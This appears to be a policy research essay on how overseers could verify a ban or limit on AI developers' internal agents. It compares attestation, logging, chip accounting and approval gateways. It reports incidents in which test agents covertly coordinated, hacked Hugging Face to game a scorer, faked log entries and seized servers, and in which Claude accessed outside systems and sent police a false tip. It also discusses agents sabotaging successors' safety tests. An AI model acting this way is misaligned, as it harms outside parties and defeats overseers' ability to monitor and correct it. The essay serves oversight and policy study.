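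There is a reasonable case for this. Employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes hold grudges, so an evaluator who published an offhand remark could seriously harm a company. An attestation also turns hearsay into a statement the company is accountable for. NPR reports that, according to OpenAI, there is a process for getting the company's statements on things assessors learn informally.

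The rule works well for facts that the company doesn't mind confirming. But suppose a developer is under a tool-only rule with the same terms, and an engineer tells an evaluator that a team has been running undeclared agents at night. The evaluator asks the developer to attest to this, in effect asking it to confess. The developer also learns from the request that somebody has talked, and probably who, since only a few people knew. If the engineer was not on the list of approved contacts, the evaluator would have had to involve the developer before the engineer could disclose any of this.

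The evaluator could try to establish the fact independently. With full access to the logs, this might take an afternoon, and the engineer's tip would have been extremely valuable even though the evaluator never published it. With access to only a handful of models and selected records, as in OpenAI's pilots, the evaluator might have no way to check. The attestation rule therefore does much more harm when the evaluator's access is narrow.

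If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo Research still has the right to say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls rights of this kind "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a violation if the company often refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose it would decline 90% of requests about real violations but only 10% of requests about harmless matters. A reader who began at even odds should then be 90% confident after a refusal that the request concerned a real violation. If the company also declined 80% of the harmless requests, citing confidentiality, the reader should be only 53% confident, so a developer could make its refusals nearly uninformative by refusing often.

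An overseer could prevent this by giving the developer a fixed time, perhaps two days, to certify whether the employee's statement was true, with an executive personally liable for the answer. If the developer did not answer, the evaluator could report the statement to the overseer without the employee's name. The overseer should receive the original tip before the developer hears of it, as with evidence that an inspector finds.

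## Agent activity the developer did not know about

A developer can also unknowingly give an overseer a wrong answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI thought they were taking a test. The same month, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic did not find out for ten weeks. Both companies knew they were running agents but not what some of those agents were doing.

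### The July incident at OpenAI

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and was supposed to have no contact with the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they targeted Hugging Face to look for clues about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it.

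About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used, so no customer could have noticed anything odd about the model.

The agents had begun leaving each other notes two months earlier, during training. OpenAI dates the main events closely enough to compare what the agents did with what people at the company knew:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
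|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note asking others for a missing file | Apparently nothing |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | They took administrator control of the shared server | An alert led on-call staff to the message board, but they advised that the test need not stop |
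| July 4–5 | They used the server so heavily that it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the server, but their leaders did not know about the message board |
| July 8–13 | They set up a new board and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| July 19 | They took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | A security alert led staff to start shutting down the test within six hours |

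Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

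OpenAI publicly admitted its role on July 21. It first described the message board at a security conference on August 5 (Fortune, 2026), 85 days after the first note.

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI knew by then what to look for.

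### What the records showed afterwards

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the attack. They had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could therefore trace a message to the agent that wrote it and read that agent's reasoning.

They estimated that about 10% of the activity was missing, partly by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one.

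OpenAI could look back further by reviewing stored reasoning from millions of runs. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also dated the first file that an agent left on the server to April 20, about three months before the alert that exposed the incident.

The choice of records greatly affected the researchers' account. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back to read 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its account significantly. An inspector who left after the first visit would have had a poorer account, even though OpenAI was trying to help.

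OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the first message boards and the later takeover of its own research computers. The researchers did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and they could not run the model mainly responsible for it. They do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

The records were not entirely reliable. METR found faked commands, all of them small and obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to fake commands affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

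### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic found some of its own incidents only after searching old transcripts. On July 30 it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it a real connection.

For that report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found a batch it had missed. The batch contained a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) on September 9. The July list was incomplete because Anthropic was wrong about which of its own tests had internet access. The company might have taken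 longer to discover this error if it had not been preparing transcripts for outsiders to read.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

The false tip came to light later that month. On July 18, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it also sells, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms.

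On September 28, Anthropic found in its test logs a false tip that Claude had sent to the police, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7 and the public on October 9. The police had not noticed the tip because it was marked as spam, but they could still find it in their records, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

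The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on somebody else's server or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the four earlier ones and says those it has identified so far had minimal impact. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request. This limits the detail it gives about each case, so outsiders cannot check most of its assessment.

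Anthropic's earlier statements may still have been true. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, reports that Anthropic had checked recent tests of unreleased models run inside its sandbox tooling and found none in which a model had broken out to reach outside systems. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and it didn't need to break out because Anthropic had sent it to real websites. But a reader of that statement, or the September one, could easily have concluded that there was nothing more to find.

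### False and mistaken declarations

A developer that wrongly declares it is running no autonomous agents may be lying or may not know about them. The overseer is equally misinformed either way, but the two cases need different remedies. Penalties for false statements, such as those for executives who certify accounts, can deter lying. They can't make a company reveal agents it doesn't know about, though they may give it a reason to look for them.

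If a regulator had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an executive could have signed a denial in good faith, since the company was still asking whether it was a victim. But one team had seen agents using a message board in May, and on-call staff had found the board again in June. Nobody had connected these facts, and the people who would have drafted the answer may not have known any of them.

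An overseer could reduce such mistakes by requiring the developer to search its logs and question its teams before signing a declaration. The declaration should also state what the search covered. If a developer wrote that it had checked "all tests that we believe had internet access", an inspector would know to ask about the other tests.

Developers also need a safe way to correct themselves. If a company faced the same fine for an honest mistake as for a lie, it would have good reason to keep quiet about an undeclared agent it discovered later. An overseer should want to encourage corrections like Anthropic's in September. A dishonest company could exploit lenient treatment by claiming to have just discovered its agents the day before an inspection, so the leniency should probably end once an inspector has asked for the records.

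The two episodes are only partial evidence about a tool-only rule. Both companies had started the agents deliberately, so we can't learn from them how often companies run agents they don't know exist. A complete ban would also have forbidden the tests in which the agents misbehaved.

Under a rule that exempted testing, OpenAI might have declared in June that it ran agents only in isolated tests, and its leaders might have believed it. But that would have been untrue for weeks by then. Developers may know even less about informal use. A company that can lose track of its official tests could easily overlook a short program that one engineer leaves running overnight.

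### Whether a company hiding agents would keep the logs

Nobody at OpenAI understood the message board while it was growing, but researchers could later trace its growth almost hour by hour from the logs. This is a strong argument for requiring logs and inspecting them afterwards, because an overseer that could not watch every agent live could still learn a great deal by reading the records a few months later.

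A rule requiring developers to keep logs for at least a year seems sensible. Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days and the January case after at least six months. It would probably have found neither if it had deleted its logs after 30 days.

OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, so the researchers had to estimate those times. An inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would need exact times as well as the record of approvals.

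The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. A tool-only rule would need broader logs, because an agent that fixed bugs all night without causing any incident would still break the rule.

But a company trying to hide its agents would probably not keep such logs. OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs when running agents was legal and the records were useful for training models and finding faults. Under a ban, the same records would be proof of a violation. Destroying them would make it harder for a company to correct its agents' mistakes or train new models on their work, but it would still have the finished code, so it might well accept those drawbacks.

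Other organizations' records would also help less. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police could each confirm what had happened because the agents had interacted with their systems, but an agent that rewrites its developer's own data loader leaves no record on anyone else's computers.

A law could make missing logs an offence in themselves. The overseer would then only have to prove that logs were missing, which is much easier than proving that an agent had run. This would work only if honest companies lost very few logs. METR noticed no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts it read, but most of them lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a sandbox had reset.

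Suppose a developer's models handle 10 million requests a day and faults destroy the logs for 1% of them. Those 100,000 unlogged requests could come from more than 300 agents, each making 300 requests. The overseer would need a far lower loss rate. It would also need an independent count of requests, perhaps from devices attached to the chips, to know how many logs should exist.

The overseer would also have to protect the logs from the company. At OpenAI, agents tried to fake their own records, and METR could compare what the agents wrote with a copy of the message board supplied by OpenAI. A company breaking a ban would control both sets of records and could alter them to match. Tamper-resistant logs would prevent that, but they would not stop the company from using machines without such logs.

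## Banning internal agents or limiting them

Lawmakers could ban internal agents or allow them up to a declared limit. Under a ban, a verifier would have to show that the developer ran no internal agents. Under a limit, the verifier would have to show that the developer had declared all its internal agents and that together they stayed within the limit.

### What a developer could still do under a ban

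In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for avoiding powerful agents. They say an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals well enough to rule this out. The result could be as bad as human extinction, and its probability is unknown, so they invoke the precautionary principle and want developers to look for something safer first.

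"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes an alternative to agents called a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Given a set of laboratory results, it would weigh several competing theories and suggest the experiment most likely to tell them apart. The system would be a tool, because people would run the experiment and add the results to the data.

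A developer could still use a Scientist AI to speed up its own AI research. Bengio and colleagues list this among its three main uses because they think it would be a safer way to build smarter systems than relying on agents. Another is checking the actions that agents propose, in case society builds agents anyway. Their proposal is for a way of building AI, not a law, so it leaves open whether a company could run a coding agent overnight.

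A Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations into the next question, as the engineer's overnight program does with an ordinary model. They propose guarding against this with technical guardrails, security around the system, and law. The first two could stop a thief or a careless employee, but the developer would control both, so they would do little to reassure an outsider about the developer itself.

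In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute opposes building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once, but would allow systems that lack at least one of these properties. A developer could keep a highly intelligent general assistant that waited for instructions. The developer could perhaps also keep an agent that did nothing except tune chip software, though a tool-only rule would forbid it.

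Aguirre proposes verifying how much computing power a company uses, but not how it uses its models. He would cap training at 10^27 operations and the running of a system at 10^20 operations a second, and have overseers track the chips. Reaching the second cap would take about 50,000 H100 chips at their theoretical top speed, so an overseer enforcing it would not detect an agent doing a task as small as rewriting a data loader.

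### What a developer would declare under a limit

The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose cover a developer's internal models under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions include which tasks the models do, which uses the company prohibits and who has access. If a company won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

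- the worrying behaviour it watches for, and its planned response
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- the safety measures around the internal models
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews

They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once, but gave this a lower priority. That makes sense for a report on risk, but a limit on the number of agents would depend on that figure.

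In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power between activities, and which actions its AI systems may take without approval. They acknowledge that the metrics can be ambiguous. Computing's share of research spending, for example, could rise because agents are replacing staff or because chips have become more expensive. They also warn that companies might understate automation "for fear of government intervention". A legal limit would be such an intervention, so companies would probably understate automation more once the figures were used to enforce it.

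*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean companies delegating all of AI research and development to internal agents, including the decisions. The paper divides handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents already do most of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Review is also shifting to AI, since Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. People still make most of the major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

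Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report on review and decisions, which they think are more informative than the share of code that AI writes. They ask for transparency and do not propose a cap. But lawmakers could turn several of these measures into limits, as in these invented examples:

| What the developer reports | Suggested by | A limit based on it | How the report could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
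| How long models run without a person steering them | Charnock and colleagues | No run longer than four hours | Somebody checks in every four hours but reads nothing |
| How it divides its computing power | Chan and colleagues | At most 5% for internal agents | The developer labels agent runs as evaluations |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Chan and colleagues | No unapproved changes to production code | Exceptions become routine |
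| Planted flaws that AI monitors and human reviewers both miss | Pistillo and colleagues | At most 2% | Reviewers try harder when they suspect a test |
| Decisions that only people may make | Pistillo and colleagues | No agent may start a large training run | Managers approve whatever an agent proposes |

The planted flaws would work like a test American airports already use, which shows fake images of weapons on the X-ray screens of security officers on duty.

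The last limit in the table looks the easiest to verify. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a company starts few of them, so an overseer could find each one and ask who approved it. There are far too many ordinary agent runs to check this way. But a signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly told to favour. They suggest giving managers deliberately bad proposals and counting how many the managers reject.

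Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 that each company set rules on who may use its internal systems and under what conditions, with a board and a dedicated team to supervise them. These measures could help an honest company stay within a limit on internal agents. An outsider would still need independent evidence, because the board and the team would belong to the company.

### What a ban would give up

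Agents have done things that a company limited to tools would have struggled to do. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, by running around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. No staff could have approved every step. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI has also advanced science without acting as an agent, for instance by predicting protein structures. A ban would therefore hold back some fields much more than others.

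A ban would end safety research by internal agents, which would be its most awkward consequence for supporters. In Anthropic's April demonstration, agents made far more progress on a safety problem than human researchers did. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in also had agents do much of their reading. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems could free people to spend more time on oversight and could watch other agents continuously, while few employees would tolerate being watched that way.

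There are good reasons to discount this benefit somewhat. The April task produced a score, so the agents could tell when they were improving. Chan and colleagues expect much safety work to be harder to measure than capabilities work, in which case agents might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Pistillo and colleagues have a more serious worry, that an agent with hidden goals could sabotage the tests of its successor. A company that used agents to make later agents safe would therefore have to trust the earlier ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models on sale from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

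Lawmakers could exempt safety research from a ban, but companies would then have a reason to describe other work as safety research. Under a limit, lawmakers could let safety teams run more agents than other teams. Companies would still gain from mislabeling work, but less, because they could run some agents for other purposes anyway.

How much to sacrifice also depends on how dangerous automated research is, and experts disagree about that. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2025 workshop where some participants saw AI for research as a mundane extension of existing software. The report still calls automated AI research a possible source of "major strategic surprise" and recommends preparing for it now.

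### Whether zero is easier to check than a number

Under a ban, an inspector can prove a violation by finding a single agent, without having to add up hours of use or settle disputes about averages. A company would also have no obvious need for accounts in agents' names or software to monitor agents. Under a limit, the same company could have thousands of such accounts, and one undeclared agent would look much like the rest.

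A ban would also make violations easier for employees to recognise. An engineer who saw any agent running would know that something was wrong. If the law instead capped the company's total agent-hours, the same engineer could not tell whether the agent had taken the company over the cap. Perhaps only five people would see the total, so an overseer would be much less likely to receive a report. A limit on each run, such as four hours without human review, would avoid this problem because anyone nearby could see a breach.

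But a ban is easier to check than a limit only when there are agents to find. If an inspector finds none, the company may still be running some, because detection thresholds are far above a single agent. A limit can allow for some undetected agents. Suppose the law allows 1,000 agents, a company declares 800, and the overseer is confident that its checks would reveal any more than 100 hidden ones. The overseer can then conclude that the company has at most 900 and is within the limit, without knowing the exact number. If 60,000 could be hidden, as in one of the earlier estimates based on chips, the overseer would learn almost nothing about compliance from the declaration. A limit is therefore easier to verify than a ban only if the overseer can detect numbers of hidden agents that are small compared with the limit.

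If the ban made exceptions for testing and AI auditors, an inspector who found an agent would also have to show that it was doing forbidden work, and the developer could dispute what the agent was for.

Opponents of a ban can also argue that it would lead people to hide their use of agents. An engineer who had relied on agents for two years might keep using them through a personal account and laptop. If some agents were allowed, a company could log their use without admitting a violation, and an overseer could check the logs against the company's chips and bills. Inspectors would also learn what normal agent use looked like, which would help them spot anything unusual.

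This argument seems right about the agents a company is willing to declare, but it is much weaker for the others. Once a company reaches its limit, any further agent is as illegal as it would be under a ban, and the company has the same reasons to hide it. The lawful agents would also make unlawful ones harder to detect. No government has tried either rule on AI developers, so there is no direct evidence of which would lead to more concealment.

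### The same 500 sessions under different rules

Suppose an inspector picks one day at random from a 30-day month and examines the list of jobs that a developer's computers started. It shows 500 agent sessions for which the developer has no logs. Nobody can say what the agents did or when they stopped. The verdict depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the inspector has to prove | Verdict on the 500 sessions |
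|---|---|---|
| Ban with no exceptions | That at least one agent ran | Violation |
| Ban with an exception for tests | That at least one session was not a test | Unclear without logs |
| Limit of 1 million agent-hours a month | That the total is above 1 million | Depends on how long the sessions lasted |
| The same limit, plus a duty to log every session | That at least one session has no log | Violation |

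The limit of 1 million agent-hours would allow about 1,400 agents to run continuously, less than 5% of the number at Anthropic in August. Suppose the developer has declared 950,000 hours and the inspector's day was typical, which would mean that 15,000 sessions went unlogged in the month. If those sessions averaged two hours, the true total would be 980,000 hours, which is within the limit. If they averaged six hours, it would be 1.04 million, which is over. The developer would exceed the limit if the average was more than three hours and 20 minutes, but the inspector could not check this without the missing records.

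Under a limit like this, a developer could benefit from losing its logs. Lawmakers could fix this by counting every unlogged session as 24 hours long. The 15,000 sessions would then add 360,000 hours and put the developer well over the limit. Alternatively, lawmakers could make a missing log a violation in itself. A logging requirement would also help with a ban if the exception for tests applied only to tests with complete logs.

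A workable limit would thus have to ban unlogged agents entirely. The overseer would still have to check whether the records were complete. The advantage over a total ban is that an honest company would be recording permitted activity and would probably want the records for its own use.

Voluntary disclosure would be much less decisive here. Charnock and colleagues list interaction logging as a safety measure that developers might report. If a company had claimed to log all internal use, its statement would have been false. If it had instead described only its main tasks and the usual length of a run, the 500 sessions might not contradict anything it had published.

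Even after finding a clear violation of the ban, a regulator would have to set a penalty. A fair penalty should depend on whether the company forgot to switch off a few short jobs or ran a hidden research department. To decide that, the regulator would need the same missing information about how many hours the agents ran and for what purpose.

### When a rival may be cheating

A developer that obeyed either rule would worry about competitors that didn't. Pistillo and colleagues explain why this worry grows as automation advances, using a formula called Amdahl's law. If agents do a share p of the work and are s times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by:

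```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)
```

If agents are ten times as fast as people and do half the work, the company moves 1.8 times as fast as before. If they do 90% of the work, it moves 5.3 times as fast, and at 99%, 9.2 times. The few tasks still done by people delay everything else, so the company is more tempted to hand each of them over to agents. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

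Actual gains are smaller, partly because experiments also need chips and time. METR estimated that Anthropic's gain was about a doubling on well-defined tasks. Even so, a company that gave up a doubling while a rival secretly kept it would fall behind by a year's worth of progress every year.

A rival would have trouble getting the whole benefit in secret, though. If overseers could detect anything above 300 agents, a cheat could hide only 1% of the number Anthropic runs today, and would probably gain far less than a doubling. Even imperfect verification could therefore make compliance bearable if it kept the number of hidden agents small, but on the most pessimistic estimates from chip accounting, a cheat could hide too many agents for this to work.

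A limit would further reduce the advantage of cheating. If every company could run 1,000 agents and one of them hid another 300, it would have 1.3 times as many as its competitors. Under a ban, a company that hid 300 agents would be the only one with any. Companies might still cheat under a limit, but the honest ones would have less reason to abandon the rule.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that any slowdown would require companies to share information about their AI development, and would require tools to verify what they share and do. He compares this to nuclear arms control. Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can end the race, and hope that safer AI would make coordination easier by giving countries many of the benefits without the agents.

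### Keeping a tool from becoming an agent

Even a developer that wanted to obey a ban might find it hard. Bengio and colleagues say a system's agency depends on its intelligence, its pursuit of goals and its "affordances", or what it can do in the world. The online critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that enough intelligence can lead to the other two "trivially". Whether or not that is right about the AI system itself, an engineer can add goal pursuit and affordances by giving the system a goal and running it in a short loop of code.

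A company could make this harder by placing all its models behind a gateway, software that runs a command only after a person approves it. Suppose Anthropic did this with its 30,000 agents, and each issued 300 commands a day. Staff would have to approve 9 million commands a day. A person who approved one every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in eight hours, so the company would need more than 3,100 people doing nothing else. In practice, it would either give up most of the agents' work or let staff approve commands without reading them.

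Under a limit, people could review an agent's work at fewer points, such as before it changed production code or started an expensive experiment. They would then have time to read what they were approving. This seems a better use of their attention, although the agent would choose its own steps between reviews.

A gateway would at least prevent most accidental violations. An engineer who bypassed it could hardly claim to have left an agent running by mistake. This would help an overseer show that a violation was deliberate, but it would not help them find the agent.

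Designing models to work poorly as agents might help more. If a developer had only Scientist AIs, and these worked poorly as agents, it would have to train a different model before it could cheat on a large scale. Overseers are much more likely to detect training than to tell one kind of inference from another. This advantage depends on how good an agent someone could make by putting a Scientist AI in a loop, which is unclear. The models that developers use today already work well as agents, so a ban would also have to deal with every existing copy of them.
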